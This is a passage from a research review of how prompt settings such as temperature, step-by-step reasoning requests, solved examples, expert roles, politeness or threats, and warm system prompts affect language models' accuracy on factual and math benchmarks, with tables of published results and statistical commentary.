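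*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful comparison for current models. Its test, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions about facts on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. The models had no search tools and were prompted to give every value they remembered. Pan and colleagues ran four open-weight models at temperatures of 0 and 1 and kept everything else the same.

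The table gives two scores in percent. The strict score requires a response to include all the documented answers. The looser score, which is closer to ordinary accuracy, requires at least one documented answer and no wrong ones.

| Model | Strict, T = 0 | Strict, T = 1 | Looser, T = 0 | Looser, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8 | 16.0 | 73.3 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9 | 20.7 | 77.3 | 77.0 |
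| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5 | 22.7 | 77.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3 | 11.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 |

No strict score changed by more than half a point, and no difference was significant by McNemar's test (p ≥ 0.53 for all). Pan and colleagues report no such test for the looser score. Each looser score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so by Wang's rule of thumb a difference of less than about 2.6 points is probably within noise. The largest difference was 1.4 points. Greedy decoding scored higher for three of the four models, and by half a point on average across all four. It may therefore have a small advantage, but the results rule out a loss of 18 points at T = 1 for these models, as in the evenly spread example.

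Temperature may have mattered so little for several reasons. For most of these facts, the models may put most of the probability on one answer. They also apparently had their built-in reasoning switched on, which would let them compare several recalled values before answering. Finally, the usual settings for the Qwen and Gemma models limit each draw to the 20 or 64 most probable tokens, and the experiment presumably kept those limits.

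*HalluHard* (2026) also found that temperature had a negligible effect on how often models made things up in longer conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding.

### Missing sweeps on frontier models

Several searches found no temperature sweep of a frontier model on SimpleQA or SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues tested thirteen commercially available models on SimpleQA Verified, but only at each provider's standard settings. Such a sweep is often impossible for the newest models because the provider rejects or ignores the temperature setting. *HalluHard* used a temperature of zero for most models but left Google's Gemini models at 1.0 on Google's advice. The temperature of OpenAI's GPT models couldn't be changed.

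The temperature a paper reports may not be the one its models ran at. Pan and colleagues report that they ran commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8, at temperature zero for their main results. But Anthropic returns an error for a custom temperature on both Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so Opus 4.8 probably did not run at zero.

A temperature sweep on these tests would also have to count wrong answers separately from refusals. Haas and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 left 64.5% of the SimpleQA Verified questions unattempted, compared with 5.4% for GPT-5. For a model that declines so many questions, "I don't know" is often the most probable response. Suppose that on some question "I don't know" has a probability of 0.5, a wrong answer has 0.3 and the right answer has 0.2. Greedy decoding would always return "I don't know", while sampling at T = 1 would be right 20% of the time and wrong 30%.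 A higher temperature could therefore raise accuracy on a test with many such questions while adding more wrong answers than right ones.

### Answering from a supplied document

Many people who set the temperature to zero for factual work give the model a contract or a report and ask questions about it. Results on this kind of reading comprehension may not carry over to recall, because the model can copy the answer from its prompt instead of remembering it.

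*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this. A program filled a database with invented facts and wrote documents from it using templates, so the right answers were known in advance and no model could have learned them in training. Roig tested 35 open-weight models with 32,000 to 200,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and ran each configuration eight times.

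A temperature of zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 (60%) of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. At the shortest length, a typical model's accuracy differed by about 2 percentage points between its best and worst temperatures. The gap rarely exceeded 3 points, though it was 8.8 for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 for Llama 3.1 405B. Accuracy at that length differed by more than 70 points between the best and worst models, so for most users, choosing a better model would help far more than changing the temperature.

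Some of the differences between temperatures are probably real. For six models that ran on two types of hardware, Roig compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores across four temperatures with the gap between the two machines' scores at temperature zero. The temperature gap was 1.3 to 9.4 times as large. Chance alone would make it about 1.8 times as large on average, because four scores tend to spread more widely than two. Five of the six models had a ratio above 1.8.

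Roig also counted fabrication, meaning answers to questions about people, things or details that don't appear in the documents. A temperature above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of the 90 combinations. That is fewer than the 68 or so expected if temperature had no effect and all four scores were equally noisy, because three of the four temperatures were above zero. Roig still concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication for most models.

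In practice, the scores at temperature zero are probably noisier, because eight nearly identical runs don't average out luck on individual questions. A noisier score comes first by chance more often than it would if all the scores were equally noisy, up to half the time in the extreme case. In that case, chance alone would produce the fabrication result, and even the 60% for overall accuracy is only modest evidence in favour of zero. The combinations also aren't independent, since many of them involve the same model.

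The clearest drawback of temperature zero was that models got stuck in loops, though this was common only with long documents. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14.1% of its responses at temperature zero and 2.1% at 1.0. With 200,000 tokens, the same increase in temperature cut GLM 4.7's rate from 2.6% to 0.05%. Loops matter little for short questions about short documents. For very long documents, a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7, which Roig recommends as a compromise, may be worth losing a point or two of accuracy.

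### How often the same answer comes back

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also help a user judge whether a factual answer is right. A model that gives the same answer 95 times out of 100 is more likely to be right than one that gives its most common answer 30 times and a dozen different answers the rest of the time.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues put each SimpleQA question to four OpenAI models 100 times at a temperature of 1, grouped identical answers and graded only the most frequent one. For all four models, the more often the top answer appeared, the more likely it was to be right. o1-preview was the best calibrated. Its accuracy roughly matched the frequency, so answers it gave about 70% of the time were right about 70% of the time. When asked instead to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it.

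*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023), an earlier comparison on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, found that repetition among sampled answers was a relatively good measure of confidence. The probability the model assigned to its answer also worked relatively well on clear questions. Both methods did better on nearly every metric than asking the model to verify its own answer.

Frequency has to be interpreted alongside temperature, because a low temperature makes the model repeat its most likely answer more often and so look more confident than it is. The match that Wei and colleagues found for o1-preview applies only to a temperature of 1. Few draws also give an imprecise estimate. If the true frequency is 50%, ten draws have a standard error of 16 percentage points, so five matching answers out of ten are hard to distinguish from seven. Grouping answers by exact wording underestimates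 the model's consistency, because it counts "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" as different answers.

A higher temperature can make wrong answers easier to spot even as it produces more of them. Cacioli measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher average token probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For Llama-3-8B-Base on TriviaQA, this rose from 75% at a temperature of 0.1 to 86% at 2.0, while accuracy fell by 26 points. The model's knowledge was the same at both temperatures, but at high temperatures many of the wrong answers probably came from sampling unlikely tokens, which lowers an answer's average probability.

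If an answer is one token long, a majority vote over enough samples returns the same answer as greedy decoding, so voting can't correct a fact that the model has learned wrongly. Agreement between samples still helps users decide which answers to look up, even if the model's temperature is fixed. For example, a user of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which always samples at 1.0, can ask the same question ten times in separate conversations and check a source if the answers differ.

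## Prompts that ask for reasoning or give examples in mathematics

Models are still much more accurate on math problems when they write out their reasoning. But telling a model to "think step by step" helps less than it once did, because many recent models write out their reasoning without being told to. Solved examples mainly help weak models and models without instruction training. For reasoning models, most of the evidence suggests that examples lower accuracy.

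### How these prompts can help

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer 17 × 24 + 89 with only a number, it must do both the multiplication and the addition before it produces the first token of 497. If it first writes that 17 × 24 is 408, that result becomes part of its input, and it only has to add 89.

Solved examples can encourage reasoning in the same way if they show the working. They also show the model what the task is and how to present the answer so that the grading program can find it.

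*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) popularized prompts containing examples with written-out reasoning and reported its largest gain for Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K. That year, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt could get models to reason without any examples.

Ariel and colleagues recently measured how much written reasoning matters by testing eight open-weight models, seven of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, in four conditions. For forced answers, as in their temperature check, they began the answer for the model and cut it short, which left no room to write out its reasoning. For requested answers, they asked for only the final answer, but the model could still write more. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

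| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 43.1 | 39.6 |
| Requested answer | 56.6 | 53.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 95.5 | 90.2 |
| Built-in reasoning on | 84.6 | 85.5 |

The step-by-step prompt scored more than 50 points higher than forced answers on both GSM8K and MATH-500. Built-in reasoning scored lower than prompted reasoning, probably because some answers were unfinished. The models used greedy decoding, and 11% to 13% of the responses with built-in reasoning reached the limit of 30,720 tokens. Among the responses that finished, accuracy was about 95% on GSM8K and 98% on MATH-500.

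### Reasoning that nobody asked for

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* that asking for reasoning helps ordinary models, especially older or smaller ones, but makes a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models. They ran each question 25 times per condition, which cuts the random error in its average score to a fifth of that from a single run. But they tested only one wording of the step-by-step prompt, which they compared with a request for the answer alone and with the bare question.

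A small gain in such a comparison may mean that written reasoning doesn't help the model, or that the model was already reasoning without being asked to. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16, including the one by Meincke and colleagues, did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in answers that were meant to be direct.

Ariel and colleagues measured the problem with w, the share of a model's requested answers that are longer than 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. They tested 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, using 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. The average w was 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and on GSM8K it ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

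Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. A grading model checked 2,525 of the requested answers for a step towards the solution. It found one in at most 1% of the short answers, but in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. Most of the remaining long answers just added text, such as a restatement of the question, so w overstates how often a model reasons.

Even so, w predicts much of the difference between the two ways of measuring the gain. Let C be a model's accuracy with the step-by-step prompt and F its accuracy with forced answers. If its long requested answers are as accurate as C and its short ones as accurate as F, its requested accuracy is wC + (1 − w)F. The gain over requested answers is then:

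C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F)

Ariel and colleagues checked this on Alibaba's commercial flagship model, Qwen4-Max, with its built-in reasoning off. On the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers (95% interval 12.5 to 19.5) but only 2.7 over requested ones (1.5 to 3.9). The model's w was 79%, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points. The model was already writing out reasoning when answers were requested, so the 2.7-point gain alone understates how much it needs written reasoning.

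The choice of baseline also affects which models seem to gain most. Changing it reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs on both math tests. On GSM8K, more accurate models gained less from the prompt when the baseline was a requested answer, but more when it was a forced answer. The finding that older and smaller models benefit most may therefore partly reflect how often newer models reason without being told to.

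The requested baseline is often the relevant one for someone deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a prompt, and the conclusion of Meincke and colleagues still holds for that comparison. The instruction can't add much if the model would have written the same working without it. The forced baseline is better for measuring how much written reasoning helps, but beginning the model's reply can itself change accuracy. Qwen3.6-35B rarely wrote working in its requested answers on MATH-500, yet it scored 50.7% when the experimenters began its reply and 36.2% when they didn't.

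### What happens when a prompt forbids reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning even when directly asked not to. In the experiment with 29 models, a third of the GSM8K answers were still longer than 16 tokens when the prompt included "Do not show any working under any circumstances".

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found the same tendency in six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With built-in reasoning turned off, or set to its minimum for Gemini, 99.7% of responses to GSM8K and MATH problems contained a visible reasoning step. When instructed to answer directly without any reasoning, the models still included such a step in 62% of responses.

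The stricter prompt lowered accuracy on these problems by about 15 points on average for the five models whose reasoning can be switched off completely. For four open-weight models, Lei and colleagues also began the reply with "The answer is" and an open box, and average accuracy fell from 84% to 33%. On yes/no questions, accuracy stayed near 85% with the stricter prompt. An instruction such as "just give the answer" may therefore reduce accuracy on calculations but not on simple judgments.

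### Examples without working

Examples that show answers without working can have the same effect as an instruction not to reason. On GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues placed five such examples before the test question. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points for forced answers and fell by 5.7 points for requested answers. The examples cut w from 43.7% to 4.0%.

The same examples can seem both helpful and harmful, depending on the comparison. Suppose a model is right 45% of the time when it writes some working and 25% when it answers straight away. If the examples raise the second figure to 28%, they seem helpful compared with the original 25% but harmful compared with the 45%.

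| | No examples | Five examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering straight away | 25% | 28% | +3 points |
| Share of answers with working | 44% | 4% | −40 points |
| Accuracy overall | 33.8% | 28.7% | −5.1 points |

When the answer is forced, the model never writes out any working, so the only effect of the examples is the improvement in the first row. When the answer is requested, the examples also lead the model to omit most of the reasoning it would otherwise write, which lowers accuracy more than the examples raise it.

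This explanation only partly fits the data. The models whose w fell most tended to be those where the effect changed sign, but the correlation was only 0.44 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.75). Still, someone who adds examples just to control the format of the answers should probably include the working too.

### Separating format from ability

The five-example experiment also included BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. The examples raised the share of properly formatted answers from 56% to 99%, which accounted for nearly all of the apparent gain in accuracy. Accuracy on requested answers rose by 21.7 points under a strict grader that accepted only boxed answers, but by 1.4 points under a grader that also accepted correct answers in other formats.

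*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar error in common evaluation software for GSM8K. The software took the last number in a response as the answer, although the prompt told the model to put its answer in a box. If a response boxed the right answer and then mentioned another number, the software marked it wrong. Examples in the prompt reduced this problem because they ended with a phrase such as "So the answer is 6", which the models imitated.

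Before Cheng and colleagues corrected this grader, prompts with examples scored higher than zero-shot prompts, which have none. After the correction, the zero-shot prompt scored highest for recent models such as Qwen2.5. Both kinds of prompt told the model to reason step by step, so the comparison isolates the effect of the examples.

Adding examples to a prompt can change which problems a model gets right while barely changing its score. Llama 3.1 8B got 91 GSM8K problems wrong both with and without eight examples. It got another 92 wrong only without the examples, and 91 wrong only with them. The examples therefore changed whether the answer was correct on 14% of the test, but the two scores differed by one question. The standard error of that difference is about one percentage point, so a real effect of more than about two points in either direction is unlikely.

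Cheng and colleagues also tried examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These usually did better than the standard examples but rarely beat the zero-shot prompt. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference to accuracy. But examples did substantially improve the accuracy of older or very small models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, even with the corrected grader.

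In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) shows how much a prompt can matter for a weak model. Hou tested OLMo-2 1B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, on all 1,319 GSM8K questions at a temperature of 1. The last column divides accuracy by the share of well-formed responses.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Well-formed responses | Accuracy among well-formed |
|---|---|---|---|
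| Question only | 0.23% | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| Instructions, no examples | 0.08% | 62.6% | 0.1% |
| Instructions, three examples | 18.27% | 94.2% | 19.4% |

The score of 0.08% represents one correct answer. Poor formatting explains only part of this low score, because 62.6% of the responses were well-formed. If those had been correct as often as the well-formed responses to the prompt with examples, accuracy would have been about 12%. Poor formatting therefore accounts for about 6 of the 18 percentage points between the two prompts.

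The other 12 points came from the examples getting the model to attempt the problems. Without them, it often filled the answer section with a copy of the question or fragments of web code. The weights were the same, so this gain isn't a difference in mathematical ability either. A model trained to follow instructions would normally attempt the problems without examples, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

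Temperature affected this model's accuracy about as much as the examples did. On 1,024 other GSM8K questions, the three-example prompt scored 42.3% with greedy decoding and 21.4% at a temperature of 1. Someone who compared one prompt under greedy decoding with another under sampling could easily attribute the difference in accuracy to the wrong cause.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer example solutions in the prompt generally raised base models' MATH-500 scores, though the effect varied by model. It omits examples for harder problems because they could limit how long the model reasoned.

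### Examples and reasoning models

DeepSeek warned in its 2025 report on R1 that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the model's performance, and recommended giving the problem without examples. According to Ariel and colleagues, DeepSeek didn't report how it obtained the answers it used for comparison. OpenAI similarly advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models.

One possible reason is that the usual examples are too simple for a reasoning model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this by using detailed solutions written by R1 as examples. For each test question, they chose the most similar examples from a collection of 114,000 problems. They tested three Qwen3 models and two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning.

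Accuracy still fell for all five models on both AIME 2025 and the science test GPQA-Diamond. Including one example in the prompt lowered AIME accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and including three lowered it by up to 35%. Drops in all ten model-test pairs are hard to explain by chance, though a single 6% drop on a 30-question test could easily be luck.

Wang and colleagues give two explanations. First, the models copied steps from examples that looked similar but needed a different method. Their illustration of this is doubtful. The test question was about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example used the same digits to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. The model split the digits into two groups with equal sums. Wang and colleagues count this as a copying error, but the test question requires it. For a number to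 be divisible by 11, the sums of its digits in odd and even positions must differ by a multiple of 11, and with these digits the only possible multiple is zero.

Second, the models sometimes missed a useful method in the example. One example solution listed every forbidden pair of neighbours, which would also have helped with a problem about choosing chairs so that no chosen chair had two chosen neighbours. Instead, the model simplified the rule to "no two chosen chairs are adjacent", which changed the problem.

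*MATH-Perturb* (2025) found a similar problem with altered competition questions. It gave models the original question and its solution as an example. The example helped nearly all models when the original method still worked. When the alteration required a new method, the example corrected some errors but introduced others, and most models gained less than 5%.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. Examples greatly improved the accuracy of the models DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

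| Model | MATH: question only | MATH: "step by step" | MATH: five examples | AIME 2024: question only | AIME 2024: five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 14.4 | 37.7 | 55.4 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| R1-7B | 29.4 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| R1-8B | 64.3 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| R1-14B | 35.3 | 61.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 | 33.0 |
| R1-32B | 42.3 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 10.0 | 43.3 |

With a single example in the prompt, R1-32B scored 56.7% on AIME, solving 17 problems instead of 3. That gain is much larger than chance would explain, while the difference between one example and five is small enough to be chance.

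But Ge and colleagues' question-only scores for the 1.5-billion-weight model, 14.4% on MATH and 3.3% on AIME, are too low to be a fair baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9% on MATH-500 and 28.7% on AIME 2024 for that model without examples. Even Ge and colleagues' five-example prompt reached only 55.4% on MATH.

Greedy decoding probably explains part of the difference. On AIME, R1-32B's responses to question-only prompts averaged 414 phrases such as "Wait", which suggests that the model was stuck in loops. Adding five examples reduced the average to 2.6. But greedy decoding can't be the whole explanation, because the 1.5-billion-weight model solved 61.7% of another set of MATH problems using it. The prompts may also have contributed. Ge and colleagues apparently used plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels instead of the chat template, and on MATH many responses to question-only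 prompts contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning.

The results for R1-8B, the only model with a reasonable baseline, support this interpretation. When given only the question, it scored highest of the five models on both tests in the table, and examples lowered its accuracy on four of the study's six tests. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.2% to 69.1%, a drop of about five standard errors. The other models' gains therefore show that examples can improve a reasoning model's accuracy when the setup is bad, but they are weak evidence that examples help a model that is already working properly.

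Examples should still help when they contain information the model needs. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested this with altered rules of mathematics that models had to work out from examples alone. GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples. Examples may also help a user with an unusual notation or answer format, but a standard competition problem already contains everything the model needs.

A prompt can also ask the model to work out what is useful in an example before it solves the new problem. Wang and colleagues asked models to compare the example with the new problem, write down any method that carried over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the example. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 34% to 48%. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the procedure takes several steps.

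### Frontier models and self-check instructions

Much of the evidence on frontier models, including the results for Qwen4-Max, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, comes from tests with built-in reasoning off or at its minimum. These tests show that strong models reason even when told not to, but they don't measure what "think step by step" adds when built-in reasoning is on. The Grok-4.1 experiment tested that and found no difference beyond chance, though it was too small to rule out a modest one. The evidence that examples hurt reasoning models comes mostly from R1 and smaller open-weight models.

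The prompt probably matters even less for the newest flagship models. Several of them always reason before answering, even without a step-by-step instruction. A user who wants more reasoning can raise the effort setting instead.

Instructions to check the answer may have become unnecessary for the same reason. Anthropic advises users of Claude Opus 5 to delete instructions such as "include a final verification step for any non-trivial task". The company says that the model already verifies its own work, so these instructions make it check too much, and that removing them saves tokens "with no loss in quality". The advice is mainly for prompts written for earlier models.

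Anthropic gives no measurements with this advice, which covers all kinds of work, so its effect on math accuracy is unknown. The advice probably also applies to Opus 5.5, since Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* doesn't list verification among the differences between the two models. Users can test the instruction by running the same problems with and without it and comparing accuracy and tokens used.

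## Prompts that set a role, a tone or a rule for not answering

Many guides suggest telling a model that it is an expert, and some users try politeness or threats. Such wording adds no information about the question, and in most tests it has changed average accuracy little or inconsistently. Telling a model to decline when it is unsure reduces wrong answers but also loses some right ones, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on the scoring rule.

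### Expert roles

In the best-known early test of roles, none did significantly better than a prompt without one. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tried 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 questions from MMLU. It worded each role four ways, including "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a lawyer", and used open-weight models from four families. With 2,410 questions, the standard error of a score is about one percentage point, so a general gain of more than two or three points would probably have shown up.

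Accuracy rose a lot when Zheng and colleagues counted only the best role for each question. But choosing that role requires knowing the right answer, as pass@K does, and with 162 roles a model gets many chances to be right. When they tried to predict the best role automatically, their predictions were often no better than picking a role at random.

Researchers at the Wharton business school repeated the test in December 2025 with six newer models, nearly 200 PhD-level questions and 300 other difficult ones. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the role matched the subject. Asking for answers in the style of a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models. The article does not include effect sizes.

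Some models also declined to answer because their assigned role lacked the expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. A model that declines 10 of 25 attempts at a question can't score above 60% on it. A badly chosen role can therefore lower accuracy by making a model abstain, even when the prompt doesn't tell it to.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that assigning an expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short description of the expert and to 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the description may shift the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

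Most of these results come from multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick the right answer from options in the prompt. A role might have a different effect when the model has to produce a number or a name. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) covers part of this gap, with tests of nine open-weight models on 27 tasks, eight of them open-ended math (GSM8K and the seven subjects of MATH).

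The expert role made performance significantly worse on 0% to 22% of the 27 tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B with an expert chosen to suit each question, which improved on ten tasks (37%) and did significantly worse on none. At a 5% threshold, chance would produce only one or two significant results, so some of these gains are probably real. Gemma-2-27B with very narrow experts did worse on six tasks and better on about three.

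Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color for the model, lowered accuracy more, by almost 30 points in the worst case. Chance exaggerates this figure because it comes from the worst name or color on a task, but every task had at least 200 questions, so chance can't explain most of the drop. Part of the drop may come from the program that extracted the answers. It searched for fixed text patterns, so it could miss a correct answer when a persona changed the layout of a response.

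### Politeness, rudeness and threats

The idea that rudeness improves accuracy comes largely from a short paper, *Mind Your Tone*. Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. GPT-4o scored 80.8% on the very polite versions and 84.8% on the very rude ones, a difference of two questions. When they ran GPT-4o on a 50-question set again in February 2026, it scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones, a difference of a fifth of a question.

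That second run appears in a longer paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), which also tested seven tones on 570 MMLU questions. The new tones were flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Two months later, in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) tested the same four models on a 570-question set drawn in the same way, but reworded the tones and told the models to show their reasoning step by step. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

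| Model | May 2026: neutral | May 2026: threat | July 2026: neutral | July 2026: threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 87.0 |

For three of the four models, the effect of a threat changed direction between the two papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was more accurate when threatened in the first paper but less accurate in the second.

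The May paper reports the 1.3-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash as significant, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.9. But the calculation compares ten runs on the same questions, so it leaves out the error that comes from which questions were chosen. The standard error of a 90% score on 570 questions is about 1.3 points, so the result is weak evidence of a gain on other questions.

The largest drops in the May paper are too big to be due to chance. Flattery lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by 10.4 points, and a threat lowered that of GPT-5-nano by 11.1. Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that tone sends a question to a different "reasoning mode" inside the model, but call this speculative. A simpler possibility is that tone changed how much working the models wrote, or how often they gave an answer letter that the scoring program could read. The July results fit this explanation. When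 every model was told to reason step by step, the gap between the best and worst tones fell from 11.1 to 0.8 points for GPT-5-nano and from 12.5 to 3.0 for Flash Lite.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also found small average effects when it compared very polite, neutral and very rude prompts on 1,446 MMLU questions from six subjects. Rudeness significantly lowered accuracy for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some humanities subjects, but the effects mostly lost significance when the subjects were pooled. The study made 54 comparisons (three models, six subjects and three pairs of tones), so chance alone would produce two or three significant results.

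In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing one of six emotions before each question and set the temperature to zero. Accuracy usually stayed close to the baseline, especially on GSM8K, where the models had to produce a number. Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely angry", added little in a separate test on medical questions. No emotion helped consistently across the three models and six tests.

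### Why single questions swing widely

A prompt's tone can change accuracy greatly on individual questions even when its average effect is small. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at Wharton, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, asking each question 100 times per prompt at temperature zero. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 percentage points higher with "Please" on one question and 63 points higher with "I order you" on another.

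The report lists the ten questions with the largest gains and the ten with the largest losses. Together, these twenty questions would move the average score by only 0.4 points, because the gains and losses nearly cancel.

Greedy decoding helps explain the size of the swings. Suppose the model is choosing between two answers, and a new opening phrase raises the probability of the right one from 49% to 51%. Accuracy on that question rises by two points at a temperature of 1, but from 0% to 100% under greedy decoding. In practice, rounding makes GPT-4o's greedy answers vary between runs, so some of these reversals are only partial. A phrase such as "please" carries no information about physics or chemistry, so it should push the model towards the wrong answer about as often as towards the right one.

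Listing only the largest differences makes the swings look only somewhat larger. If the model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly whichever prompt was used, the largest of 198 differences in each direction would be about 20 points. All twenty listed differences are at least 22. This calculation assumes independent runs, but at temperature zero the state of the server could affect many neighboring runs in the same way.

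On average, neither wording was better for both models. The report counts how many questions a model answered correctly in most of its 100 attempts. On this measure, GPT-4o did 4.0 points better with the command (p = 0.065), while the smaller GPT-4o mini did 6.6 points better with "Please" (p = 0.006). The second result is significant alone, but it would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 comparisons the group made between prompts.

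Telling the model how to write its final answer mattered more than politeness. With that instruction, GPT-4o got 30% of the questions right on all 100 attempts, compared with 21% without it. The share it got right on most attempts barely changed, so the instruction made the model more consistent without clearly making it right more often.

### Tone mixed with a request for brevity

Rude prompts often ask for short answers too. The rude prompt in the July 2026 test included "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", so its results combine the effects of tone and brevity.

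GPT-4o's responses fell from 270 tokens with the neutral prompt to 223 with the rude one, while its accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote less, 725 tokens instead of 800, but its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.7%. Flash Lite wrote a third more with the rude prompt than with the neutral one, even though the rude prompt asked for brevity, and its accuracy fell by 3.0 points. The neutral prompt also encouraged short responses, because it asked for a single letter.

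An instruction to be brief probably does the most harm when it makes the model leave out working it needs. In the experiment by Lei and colleagues, telling models to answer math problems directly lowered their scores by about 15 points. Recalling a name or a date requires less working, but a very short answer leaves no room to correct a mistaken assumption in the question.

### Warm system prompts

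Developers often ask for a warm or caring tone in the system prompt, where it affects every answer. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) compared eight system prompts on 11 datasets, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Four prompts ranged from a minimal one, which asked for direct, concise answers without emotional language, to an extreme one, which made emotional connection the highest priority. A fifth, called "global warmth", told the model to write like the user's closest friend. The other three limited warmth to suitable occasions or put accuracy first.

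The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the prompts. TriviaQA and the medical exam test MedQA have 500 questions each here.

| System prompt | GPT-4o-mini: GSM8K | TriviaQA | MedQA | Llama: GSM8K | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 91.5 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 39.0 | 66.4 | 55.0 |
| Moderate empathy | 87.8 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 39.4 | 68.8 | 53.0 |
| Extreme empathy | 86.1 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 39.0 | 70.2 | 51.6 |
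| Global warmth | 84.6 | 62.0 | 73.2 | 64.6 | 69.2 | 42.6 |
| Warmth only for emotional topics | 90.4 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 61.8 |
| Accuracy first | 88.6 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 45.3 | 68.0 | 58.6 |

GPT-4o-mini scored 6.9 points lower on GSM8K when the prompt asked for warmth on all topics than with the minimal prompt. The difference is more than five standard errors, even in an unpaired comparison. Asking for warmth only on emotional topics avoided nearly all of that loss.

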